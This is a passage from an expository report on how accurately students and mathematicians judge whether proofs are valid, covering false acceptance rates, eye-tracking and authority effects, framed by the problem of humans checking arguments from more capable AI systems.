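# How well humans validate arguments written by systems more capable than they are

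## What validating an argument means and how it is scored

AI systems now write proofs, technical answers and long explanations for people who could not have written them and who must then decide whether to accept them. For example, language models recently wrote solutions to research problems about Banach spaces, a central object of functional analysis, and mathematicians then checked the solutions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports that many passed, but checking them took someone who understood the definitions, the cited results and the literature around each problem. Most people who have to judge a model's argument lack that background or have it in a different subject.

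Researchers in mathematics education, AI evaluation and AI safety have each partly measured how often people misjudge arguments. They have not all measured the same thing, so it helps to define the terms first.

### Reading in order to decide

Validation is reading an argument to decide whether it establishes its conclusion. Selden and Selden, who named the activity, treat it as active reading in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003). In their view, a reader who neither accepts nor rejects a line has made an error, even if the line is correct, because they have not tested it. This report calls the person who validates an argument the evaluator, though some studies use "grader", "referee" or "judge". It calls an argument flawed if it does not establish its conclusion.

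Reading an argument to understand it is different from validating it. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, point out that a reader who wants to comprehend a proof starts by assuming that it is valid because of who wrote it or where it appeared. Professionals do this too. When Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, all nine said they read published proofs for ideas they could use in their own work, and two said they did not read them to check correctness. Assuming validity may be sensible for a paper that has already been refereed, but it is riskier with a model's output, which perhaps nobody has checked. Asking the model to explain a hard step again can make the argument much easier to follow without helping the reader judge whether it is sound.

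Validating an argument is also different from judging whether its conclusion is true. OpenAI released eleven preprints, each claiming progress on a central mathematical problem, and an automated refereeing system called OSVerify found in each a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal review had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Anyone who accepted the drafts because the theorems looked right was correct about the main theorems but wrong about the arguments. That error matters when the argument is the reader's only evidence, because someone who accepts bad arguments for true conclusions has no protection when a conclusion is false.

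### Warrants, gaps and the reader's three tasks

Take the claim that if the square of a whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n itself is a multiple of 3. The claim is true. Here is an attempt to prove it, condensed from one that a student wrote and that Selden and Selden analysed:

1. n² = 3x for some whole number x.
2. So n × n = 3x.
3. So n is a multiple of 3.

Each "so" needs a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes a warrant as the general principle that specifies how a new assertion follows from earlier ones. The warrant for line 2 is the meaning of squaring. Line 3 has no stated warrant. If 4 replaces 3 throughout, the lines read equally well, but 6² = 36 = 4 × 9, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. The step from line 2 to line 3 must therefore use a property that 3 has and 4 lacks,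 which is that 3 is prime. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors.

A step whose warrant is missing is a gap. This one can be filled, as the last sentence shows, though filling it takes nearly all the work of proving the theorem. Gaps are not defects in themselves. A proof with every logical step written out would be impractically long, and Andersen (2020), who interviewed mathematicians about how they referee, observes in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that they often leave gaps on purpose. An evaluator who rejected every proof with a gap would reject nearly all published mathematics. But it can be impossible to tell from the gap itself whether the author skipped the step because it was easy or because they had no argument for it.

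Inglis and Alcock break the work at each step into three tasks: notice that a warrant is needed, infer the one the author intended, and judge whether it is valid. A reader could fail at any of these on line 3. The line starts with the same word as line 2 and is about as short, so a reader may not notice that it makes a much larger claim. A reader who does notice might guess that the student was relying on the principle that any number dividing a product divides one of the factors. That is a natural guess, but the principle is false, as the example with 4 shows, and a reader who misses this could accept the argument for a bad reason.

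Gaps in an argument are hard to notice, even for the person who wrote it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how a reviewer advised its author to rewrite a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The author had never written Lean and spent months on the rewrite, with AI coding agents writing most of the code. To formalise the last step, the author had to state as a separate claim something the manuscript had passed over, which revealed that the manuscript contained no proof of it.

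Readers who cannot carry out the three tasks can still judge an argument by its surface features, the properties a person can see without following the logic, such as notation, layout, fluency and a confident tone. These features can mislead readers in both directions. Weber cites work by Martin and Harel on trainee elementary school teachers, who would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and reject valid proofs written as paragraphs.

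### Two error rates and a base rate

To score an evaluator, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning an independently established answer to whether each argument is sound. Without it, a study can report how far evaluators agree with one another but not how often they are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed arguments that an evaluator accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound arguments that the evaluator rejects. Researchers need both rates because an evaluator could get a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting every argument.

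A user usually wants to know how far to trust an argument that has passed the check. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all the arguments checked that are flawed. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 arguments, accepts 50% of the flawed ones and rejects 10% of the sound ones.

| Of 100 arguments | 10 flawed at the start | 50 flawed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and accepted | 5 | 25 |
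| Sound and accepted | 81 | 45 |
| Accepted in all | 86 | 70 |
| Flawed share of those accepted | 5.8% | 35.7% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in both columns. With base rate b, false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r, the flawed share of accepted arguments is ba / (ba + (1 − b)(1 − r)). To bring that share back down to 5.8% when half the arguments are flawed, this evaluator would have to cut its false acceptance rate ninefold, from 50% to about 5.6%.

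A single accuracy figure doesn't show most of this. When 10 arguments in 100 are flawed, the evaluator in the table gives the right verdict 86 times, while someone who accepts every argument without reading it is right 90 times.

The experimenter also chooses the base rate of flawed arguments. Three of the four arguments that Selden and Selden gave to students were flawed, but that proportion is not evidence of how often a given AI system produces flawed ones. So the share of accepted arguments that are flawed does not carry over from a study to ordinary use. The two error rates carry over better, though probably not perfectly, since people who expect few errors may look less hard for them.

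How well people validate arguments also depends on what counts as catching a flaw. Weber describes an earlier study in which Alcock and Weber gave thirteen undergraduate mathematics majors a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them for legitimate mathematical reasons. The success rate was therefore nearly half if rejecting the proof was enough, but about 15% if the reason also had to be legitimate. The stricter score seems the better guide to how such readers would do on the next argument, because someone who rejects one flawed proof for a mistaken reason may well accept another.

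Small studies sometimes produce a perfect record, and it is easy to read too much into one. Say an evaluator catches all n flawed arguments in a test. If the true miss rate (the false acceptance rate under another name) is m, and the judgments are independent, the chance of a clean sweep is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When an evaluator catches all n flaws, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is roughly 3/n for all but small n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ten catches out of ten give an upper limit of 26%, so the record is compatible with an evaluator who misses one flaw in four. Thirty out of thirty lower the limit to 9.5%. A limit below 1% requires about 300 flawed arguments without a single miss, which is more than is practical for most studies with expert readers. The formula also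 assumes that the catches are independent. If all ten flaws are of one kind, ten catches provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Repeated attempts and panels of evaluators who share a blind spot raise a similar problem.

### Supervising a more capable system

In AI safety, these error rates bear on scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two slightly different definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues focused on making good use of limited human oversight, while in 2022 Bowman and colleagues focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Lack of time and lack of ability are different problems, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names both as reasons human supervision is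 hard to scale. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue opposing sides and a human judges their arguments instead of the underlying task. The human still has to validate the arguments, but the hope is that this will be easier than judging the task itself. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production. Developers do increasingly use AI to oversee AI, however, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that this may leave human operators struggling to verify the oversight itself.

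A system can be more capable than its evaluator in several ways, which need not occur together. It may know more, for example, so a step in its argument can rest on a theorem the evaluator has never seen. The evaluator then cannot tell whether the step is justified, however carefully they read it.

A system may also reason further, producing arguments with more steps than a person can comfortably keep in mind. Longer arguments also give readers more chances to doubt a sound step. A reader who wrongly doubts one sound step in a hundred has about an 87% chance of doubting at least one step in a sound argument of 200 steps, if the errors are independent. A reader who rejected an argument over any doubt would reject almost every long one. In practice, people must learn to dismiss some of their doubts, and some of those doubts will be about steps that are wrong.

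The gap in capability may also lie in how persuasively the system writes. A struggling student's errors often come with muddled notation, which gives the reader a hint about where to look. A fluent model can produce the same clean layout and steady tone whether or not a step is correct. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that estimates the probability of successful oversight as a function of the size of the capability gap. The kind of gap presumably matters a good deal too when the evaluator is human.

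### Why proofs are the main test case

Mathematicians treat a proof's validity as independent of who reads it, which makes ground truth possible. A confirmed error that nobody can repair establishes that an argument is flawed, but failing to find errors is only weak evidence that it is valid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript by Q. Tang in which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three times in total and reported no problems. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof again.

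Formal proof gives a much firmer answer. In Lean, a deliberately small program checks that each step obeys the rules of logic, so, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, nobody needs to trust the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof. However, the paper cites an audit in which 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result without proof. Listing the assumptions a proof uses reveals the placeholder, but a person still has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, to check that they say what the author meant. A formal check also covers only the formal version, so a prose argument for the same theorem can still have a gap.

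Unlike proofs, arguments about medicine, law or software safety rest on factual premises as well as logic, often support a conclusion without establishing it, and usually have no equivalent of Lean to settle who was right. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes a related limit on supervising models step by step, which is that the good results come from mathematical problems whose steps have locally checkable answers, and open-ended work often has none. On the other hand, someone judging a claim about software can run the program, and someone judging a factual claim can look it up, while the reader of a proof usually has only the text. Error rates measured on proofs could therefore be too high or too low for other subjects.

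## Students and mathematicians judge the same short proofs

Short proofs about whole numbers are a good place to start measuring false acceptance because every reader knows the terms and a single counterexample can show that a step is wrong. Selden and Selden gave four such arguments to students, and Inglis and Alcock later gave the same four, plus two more, to students and mathematicians. Nearly all the participants could understand the material, so they had an easier job than someone checking the work of a more capable system.

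### Eight students and four arguments

Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates, half of them preparing to teach mathematics, who were about a month into a course on writing proofs. Each student first tried to prove the theorem from the earlier example of a missing warrant, that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Two succeeded. All eight then thought aloud while reading four arguments that earlier students had handed in on a take-home test.

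1. Argument 1 treats odd and even n² separately, although being odd or even has nothing to do with being a multiple of 3. The odd half ends where it began, with n² being a multiple of 3. The even half writes n as a multiple of 3 from the start.
2. Argument 2 supposes that n is not a multiple of 3. Then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and in both cases n² is one more than a multiple of 3.
3. Argument 3 jumps from n × n = 3x to the conclusion. This is the gap from the earlier example.
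4. Argument 4 sets n = 3m and works out that n² = 3(3m²). That proves the converse, namely that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n².

Selden and Selden count only argument 2 as a proof. The students gave these verdicts:

| Argument | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flawed) | 3 accept, 4 reject, 1 unsure | 3 accept, 5 reject |
| 2 (sound) | 5 accept, 3 unsure | 8 accept |
| 3 (flawed) | 1 accept, 4 reject, 3 unsure | 2 accept, 6 reject |
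| 4 (flawed) | 4 accept, 2 reject, 2 unsure | 1 accept, 7 reject |

At first the students were right 15 times out of 32, which Selden and Selden describe as no better than chance. That is a little harsh, because the 32 include "unsure" answers, and 15 of the 23 definite verdicts were right. In all eight wrong verdicts at the start and all six at the end, students accepted a flawed argument.

The students gave 15 correct verdicts at first and 26 at the end. In between, the interviewer, who also taught the course, asked them about their reasoning without telling them which arguments were proofs. The students also reread all four arguments together, and they could no longer answer "unsure" for the final verdict. Selden and Selden mostly credit the interviewer's questions and the reflection they prompted, but without a comparison group nobody can separate the effects of those from the effects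 of rereading and practice.

The rise is also less impressive than it looks, because nine of the eleven extra right verdicts correspond to the nine "unsure" answers that disappeared. Acceptances of flawed arguments fell only from 8 in 24 to 6 in 24, and the whole drop was on argument 4.

One student's reading of argument 4 shows how the questions could help. The student, whom the paper calls KC, read it once and thought it was a proof. When the interviewer asked whether she had finished, she said the argument showed that m, not n, was a multiple of 3. She thought for 30 seconds and rejected it. When she was then asked where m had come from, she saw that the argument had started in the wrong place.

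Another student, JB, was inclined to reject argument 1 because it contained the equation n² = 9n², which made no sense to him. The interviewer suggested that the author had perhaps meant 9m². JB agreed, kept working and, having no other objection, eventually accepted the argument "after variable renaming".

### Eighteen students and twelve mathematicians

Inglis and Alcock asked 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University to judge six arguments without an interviewer. Participants read each argument alone on a screen for as long as they liked, then chose "valid" or "invalid". Arguments 1 to 4 were the ones above. Argument 5 derives the integral of 1/x as a limit of the formula for other powers of x, and argument 6 claims to prove that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4. The researchers told participants that students had written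 the first four and that the last two were submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

| Argument | Students: valid | Students: invalid | Mathematicians: valid | Mathematicians: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three, which the next section covers. The students accepted the clearly mistaken arguments in 28 of 54 judgments (52%), and the mathematicians in 0 of 36.

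Students accepted flawed arguments 52% of the time, and 11 of the 18 (61%) accepted argument 2. If argument 2 is sound, as Selden and Selden hold, then students accepted a sound argument only slightly more often than flawed ones. Suppose students with these rates check a pile of arguments, half of which are flawed. By the formula given earlier, 46% of the arguments they accept will be flawed, barely less than the 50% in the original pile. One sound argument is weak evidence for an acceptance rate, but the result agrees with Alcock and Weber's study, in which only two of thirteen students rejected a flawed analysis proof for a legitimate reason.

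Argument 4 gives the most direct comparison between the two studies. Among the students reading alone, 11 of 18 accepted it. In the interviews, 4 of 8 accepted it at first and only 1 did at the end. The groups came from different countries and the samples are small, but many students seem to see the flaw only when someone keeps them at the task.

The mathematicians caught the flaw in all 36 of their judgments, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on their miss rate at about 8%. That limit should be treated with caution because the rule assumes independent judgments, and these 36 came from only 12 people and three arguments. A careful reader would probably catch all three flaws, and all twelve readers would probably catch an easy one. In *Skimming* (2013), Inglis and Alcock raise the same objection to critics who treat each reader-argument pair as a separate data point.

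Counting people instead of judgments gives a weaker limit. None of the 12 mathematicians accepted any of the three arguments, which is compatible with up to 22% of mathematicians accepting at least one of them. Counting arguments gives a still weaker limit because there were only three. Up to 63% of clearly flawed arguments could fool at least one of the twelve. Both limits assume random samples, but neither the mathematicians nor the arguments were chosen at random.

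The mathematicians' false acceptance rate of zero also depends on leaving out the contested cases. If argument 3 counts as flawed, as Selden and Selden judge it, the mathematicians accepted 5 flawed arguments out of 48, or about 10%. The gap between students and mathematicians on each of the three clear cases is still too large to be plausibly due to chance. But the study does not establish that experts' false acceptance rate is near zero, even for proofs this short.

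### The false line in argument 6

Argument 6 is the most instructive of the six because eight of its nine lines are fine. In condensed form, with "remainder" meaning the remainder after division by 4, it goes:

1. Suppose only finitely many primes have remainder 1.
2. List them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
3. Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4.
4. Then a has remainder 1.
5. Every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1.
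6. Each prime on the list divides p₁p₂…pₙ but does not divide 4.
7. So no prime on the list divides a.
8. So a has remainder 1 but no prime factor with remainder 1.
9. This is a contradiction.

Line 2 needs only the fact that a finite set can be listed, and line 3 is a definition. Line 4 relies on the unstated warrant that the product of two numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, because (4s + 1)(4t + 1) = 4(4st + s + t) + 1. Adding 4 does not change the remainder. Lines 6 and 7 also hold, because a prime that divided both a and the product would also divide their difference, which is 4.

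Line 5 is false because two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 can multiply to give a number that leaves remainder 1. For example, 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3.

The error is fatal because line 5 is the only source of the contradiction. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9. This number has remainder 1, as line 4 requires, and 5 does not divide it, as line 7 requires. Line 8 is also correct, since 9 = 3 × 3 has no prime factor with remainder 1. None of this is contradictory, because a number with remainder 1 can have only prime factors with remainder 3.

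A reader could easily mistake line 5 for a standard fact, because a very similar claim is true. A number with remainder 3 must have a prime factor with remainder 3, since its prime factors are all odd, and if they all had remainder 1, their product would too. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis had students read a valid proof that uses this claim to show that infinitely many primes have remainder 3. Argument 6 follows nearly the same pattern. Its conclusion is also true, so testing the theorem on examples such as 5, 13, 17 and 29 will never expose the problem. The reader has to test line 5 itself, and the numbers 5, 9, 13 and 17 are enough.

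Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument. Some of the mathematicians who rejected it may have already known the valid proof and known that it does not carry over to remainder 1. They would then have caught the error more through familiarity with the subject than through close reading, and their record would be weaker evidence of how well they would judge mathematics that is new to them.

### Where the readers looked

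Cameras in the monitor tracked participants' eyes as they read. Students spent 55% of their viewing time on formulae, and mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at formulae for roughly six minutes over the six arguments, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words. Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a sign that students pay less attention to logic, which is mostly expressed in the words. In argument 6, for example, the false line is a sentence in plain English. But students may also have found the notation harder to read, since each time their eyes rested on a formula they stayed for 433 milliseconds on average, compared with 343 for mathematicians.

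Interviews by Selden and Selden also provide evidence that students rely on surface features. The students mostly found local errors in notation and calculation. Five of the eight complained about notational errors such as n² = 9n² in argument 1. Only the two who had proved the theorem themselves pointed out that argument 4 proved the converse. The one student who still accepted argument 4 at the end wrote that it was the easiest for her to understand.

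Healy and Hoyles, whose work Inglis and Alcock review, found that school students expected teachers to give algebraic arguments the best mark even when the algebra was nonsense. A study by Segal, which Hodds and colleagues summarise, followed undergraduates through their first year. The students became less willing to accept a handful of examples as a proof. They also became more willing to accept both a valid and an invalid argument that used general notation and looked deductive, which suggests that they learned what a proof looks like before they learned how to check one.

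Some errors occur simply because students do not read the theorem first. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) cite research in which students admitted this after failing to notice that an argument proved the theorem's converse.

Mathematicians also shifted their gaze between lines more often than students did, about 79 times per argument compared with 53. Most of the extra shifts were between neighbouring lines. To find out whether readers were looking for warrants, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of argument 6 looked back from a line to the one before and then returned. They compared steps that need a warrant, such as the one from line 4 to line 5, with steps that do not, such as the introduction of a definition. Mathematicians made 14.9 more of these returns at steps that need a warrant than at the others,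 and students made 5.0 more.

This fits the idea that experts work harder to connect each line with the last, but the evidence is weak. Six of the eight steps needed a warrant, and the comparison seems to use counts, not rates per step, so a reader who looked back more often everywhere would also show a bigger difference between steps that needed a warrant and steps that didn't. The result was also only just statistically significant (p = .046). And because mathematicians know far more than first-year students, comparing the two groups can't show whether looking back is what catches errors.

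### What experts say about how they read

Neither group describes its own reading very reliably. The students Selden and Selden interviewed said they checked proofs step by step. Several said they would try an example, but few seemed to.

Mathematicians often report that they skim a proof for its structure before reading it in detail. Weber heard this in his 2008 interviews, and in a later survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often do this with a proof in a respected journal. But when Inglis and Alcock tracked mathematicians' eye movements, the mathematicians had on average used half of their reading time before they first looked at an argument's last line. One said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof first, but her eye movements did not match that description.

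Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that the arguments were too short to need skimming. They also reanalysed the data and concluded that half of the mathematicians had finished a first pass through argument 5 within 30% of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock responded that a single stray glance could produce such a figure. One supposed skimmer had looked at the last line 0.6% of the way through and did not look at it again until 51%.

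The objection about length was fair, and a later study addressed it. For *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) asked ten mathematicians each to bring a research paper they had been planning to read, and these ran from 4 to 53 pages. Participants read as if preparing a short published review, which gave them good reason to look for the main ideas first. The researchers counted a reading as a skim if the person's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten skimmed, a result compatible with up to 26% of mathematicians skimming, but not with 92%.

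The mathematicians may, however, have described their reading accurately. Inglis and Alcock suggest that what mathematicians call a skim could be a much longer process, perhaps the whole session of up to an hour, with the line-by-line check coming later or not at all. Participants may also have skimmed less than usual because they had to page through the paper on a screen with the cursor keys. Either way, a reviewer's description of how they checked an argument is poor evidence of what they did.

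The mathematicians with research papers were reading to understand, not to validate, but this may matter less than one would expect. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) had experts and novices read one proof to understand it and another to assess its validity. The readers' eye movements hardly differed between the two tasks. People asked for a verdict could still apply a stricter standard to the same lines, which an eye tracker would not detect. But the finding suggests that simply telling people to check an argument may not change how they read it.

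### Teaching students to explain each line

If students miss errors because they read without looking for warrants, a short lesson in looking for them might help. Hodds and colleagues tested such a lesson, called self-explanation training. It teaches students to stop after each line and ask whether they understand its idea, why the author used that idea, and how it connects with earlier lines or with things they already know. Loughborough University describes the training as a self-study booklet that takes about 20 minutes. The booklet also teaches students not to confuse explaining a line with paraphrasing it or noting that it makes sense.

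In the first of three experiments, 76 undergraduates either took the training or read about the history of right-angled triangles. They then studied the proof about primes with remainder 3 and answered questions on it. Trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average and the others 14.2, a difference of almost one standard deviation. When commenting on the proof line by line, the trained students also gave nearly twice as many explanations that used a definition or theorem not stated in the text (6.0 against 3.2), which is roughly what inferring a warrant means.

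A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students, and those who had taken the training shifted between lines more often, as mathematicians do. In a third, held in ordinary lectures with 107 first-year students, the training had a smaller effect (0.41 standard deviations), most of which remained 20 days later (0.35).

All three experiments measured comprehension by asking students what terms meant, why steps followed and how the method would apply elsewhere. The students did not have to decide whether an argument was sound. Hodds and colleagues consider their results consistent with the view that students overlook logical errors because they don't read thoroughly. That may be right, but the experiments did not measure how often students overlooked errors.

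The training might help students validate proofs somewhat, because a student who asks why line 5 of argument 6 follows has at least noticed that it needs a warrant, and might then test it with one or two numbers. But the training asks for an explanation of every line, and people can find explanations for false lines. A student might explain line 5 by recalling that the product of two numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1, which is true but doesn't support line 5. In the first experiment, the training did not significantly reduce the number of false explanations.

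Explanations may help readers less when someone else supplies them than when readers work them out themselves. Roy and colleagues compared students who read a proof on paper with students who studied it on a screen with spoken commentary and highlighting for each part. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but two weeks later the commentary group had lost 2.8 points out of 18 and the paper group had lost 1.3, though students had rated such material highly in an earlier survey. Someone who asks a model to explain its own proof line by line is in a similar position to the commentary group, but this study also did not measure validation.

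Researchers could test the training's effect on validation directly by giving argument 6 to trained and untrained students and counting how many accept it. If the training halved the 44% acceptance rate found at Loughborough, about 70 students in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The students would also have to judge some sound arguments, in case the training merely made them more suspicious of every argument.

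## How mathematicians decide to accept a step, and when they disagree

Eye tracking can show that a mathematician looked back at the previous line, but not what persuaded them that one line followed from the other. To find out, Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory. All eight did research and had refereed for journals. None specialised in number theory, though three used it in their work.

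Weber presented the first four arguments, which were arguments 1 to 4 from the previous section, as students' work and the other four as possible submissions to an expository journal. One of the second four was argument 6, which has the false line about prime factors. The other three were valid, and two of those had appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. The eight readers had 45 minutes for this second set, and only two of them finished it.

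None of the eight accepted argument 1, 4 or 6, so they did as well on the clear mistakes as the twelve mathematicians at Loughborough. The study adds a step-by-step record of how they reached their judgments.

### What happened at 225 steps

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a reader met an assertion they could reasonably judge.

| What the reader did | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
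| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |
| Doubted it, then accepted it after a subproof | 15 |
| Doubted it, then accepted it for an informal reason | 33 |
| Doubted it, then accepted it because of examples | 19 |
| Doubted it, then accepted it in some other way | 10 |

The 122 silent acceptances are the largest group and the least informative, since thinking aloud doesn't capture checks readers make without words. Of the 77 doubts that ended in acceptance, 71 came up in the journal-style arguments.

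Several of Weber's examples come from a proof about perfect numbers. A number is perfect if its divisors, including itself, add up to twice the number, as with 6, where 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. Part of the proof shows that a perfect number n cannot leave remainder 3 after division by 4. In condensed form, with "remainder" again meaning the remainder after division by 4:

1. Suppose n has remainder 3. Then n is not a perfect square.
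2. So the divisors of n fall into pairs, d and n/d, and each pair multiplies to n.
3. In each pair, one number has remainder 1 and the other has remainder 3.
4. So each pair adds up to a multiple of 4, and so do all the divisors together.
5. But the divisors of a perfect number add up to 2n, which has remainder 2.

One mathematician checked line 1 with a subproof that would pass as a proof almost as written. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4(k² + k) + 1, so an odd square always has remainder 1 when divided by 4, never 3.

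The same mathematician accepted line 3 informally, asking how else two numbers could multiply to give remainder 3. The idea was right, since there are only a few combinations of remainders to try and no others work, but the mathematician did not check them.

The 19 acceptances from examples were of four kinds:

- In seven cases the example revealed a general reason. One reader tested line 2 on the number 8, whose divisors pair up as 1 with 8 and 2 with 4. The reader then saw that each pair has one number below the square root of 8 and one above, which would be true of any number that isn't a square.
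- In six cases the reader looked for a counterexample and failed to find one. Faced with the claim that every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, one reader tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 5 and 6, and decided that it sounded reasonable.
- In four cases the reader spotted a pattern. For line 1, one mathematician worked out that the squares of 5, 6, 7 and 8 have remainders 1, 0, 1 and 0. After also checking 24, this reader concluded that no square has remainder 3.
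- In two cases one example was enough. The claim was that 3 to any even power, plus 1, leaves remainder 2 after division by 8. The reader tried 3² + 1 = 10 and moved on.

In 12 of the 19 cases, a research mathematician accepted a general claim without giving a general reason for it. These 12 are about 6% of the 199 acceptances.

### How risky is it to check a step with examples?

Argument 6 gives some idea of the risk. Its false line is that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1. This fails for only four of the twelve numbers with remainder 1 from 5 to 49 (9, 21, 33 and 49), so a reader who tested one of the twelve at random would miss the error two times in three, and a reader who tested two would miss it 42% of the time. All eight of Weber's mathematicians rejected the argument, but checks as brief as some of those above could easily have missed the error.

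Mathematicians do not treat all examples alike. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) describes an experiment in which Weber gave 97 mathematicians evidence that a certain sequence never contains a perfect square. Everyone learned that a computer had checked the first 10,000 terms. One group learned only that none of those terms was a square, and on average rated the evidence 16 out of 100 for persuasiveness. The other group learned that the terms alternated between remainders 2 and 3 after division by 4, which no square has, and gave an average rating of 44. The difference makes sense because most large numbers are not squares, so a long run of non-squares is unremarkable, while 10,000 terms are unlikely to follow a strict pattern of remainders by chance.

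A well-known trap for students is the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square for any positive integer n. The claim is false, but the smallest counterexample is an n of about 10²⁵.

Weber offers two possible reasons why readers accepted steps based on examples. They may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof but not bothered to do so, or they may have wanted only enough confidence to carry on reading. They were not asked which. Weber and colleagues report a survey of 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience. In it, 43% agreed that when refereeing they quite often check a doubtful statement with one or more well-chosen examples, assume it is correct and read on, while 28% disagreed. A fair number of referees may therefore accept a step they consider probably true without proving it.

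The evidence doesn't show whether these habits cause many errors or few. Three of the four journal-style arguments were valid and every reader rejected the fourth, so practically every step that readers came to accept in them was sound. Any method of settling doubts would look reliable on such material, even guessing "yes". To measure the risk, a study would need to include false steps that hold in the few examples a reader might try.

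The perfect-number proof also left some experts unsure, although it is valid, only twenty lines long, and in Weber's view suitable for an advanced undergraduate course. Four of the eight mathematicians accepted it. The other four could not decide whether one of its assertions was justified, though one of them called the proof "probably valid". None of the eight spent more than twenty minutes on it, whereas a referee might take weeks. Still, an experiment that allowed only "valid" and "invalid" as answers would have recorded four guesses as if they were judgments.

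### When the author is someone the reader trusts

Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. Four said they were more inclined to treat a dubious step as a mistake if a student had written it. One explained that with a colleague's proof, they would assume the steps were probably correct and work hard to justify each one.

This is partly a sensible use of base rates, since students' proofs contain more errors. It also reduces false rejections, because a reader who keeps working at a puzzling step will sometimes find the missing justification. But a reader determined to find a justification may accept a bad one.

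People's reports of how they read are weak evidence, as the studies of skimming showed. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) therefore ran three online experiments, described in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*. Participants rated the persuasiveness of each of three arguments on a scale from 0 to 100. For each argument, they were randomly assigned to see or not see the name of its source.

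Two of the three arguments were not formal proofs. One came from a talk by Timothy Gowers and supports the conjecture that a million sevens in a row occur somewhere in the digits of π. The digits appear to behave like random ones, and a random sequence would eventually contain such a run. The other was a diagram that J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed of a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The third was a conventional proof. The first and third experiments used a textbook proof by induction, and the second used a harder proof by George Pólya about the area under a curve.

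The first experiment had 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates, the second 71 mathematicians and the third 214. The mathematicians' average ratings were:

| Argument | Experiment | Source hidden | Source named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π (Gowers) | 1 | 35.8 | 45.9 | +10.1 |
| | 2 | 27.8 | 40.0 | +12.2 |
| | 3 | 24.2 | 35.8 | +11.6 |
| Diagram (Littlewood) | 1 | 36.1 | 53.4 | +17.3 |
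| | 2 | 39.8 | 63.5 | +23.7 |
| | 3 | 36.2 | 47.6 | +11.4 |
| Induction proof (textbook) | 1 | 82.2 | 80.3 | −1.9 |
| | 3 | 90.4 | 83.9 | −6.5 |
| Area proof (Pólya) | 2 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 0.0 |

A famous name made both informal arguments more persuasive in all three experiments, by a third to three quarters of a standard deviation. In the third experiment, the names added about 11 points even though participants were told to use only the information in the argument.

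The names did not make the formal proofs more persuasive. The evidence for this is fairly solid for the induction proof, where the two tests together make a gain of more than about one point unlikely. The evidence is much weaker for Pólya's proof. Only 60 mathematicians rated it, so the true effect could have been as large as 15 points in either direction, more than the effect for Gowers's argument.

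### Does authority count only where doubt remains?

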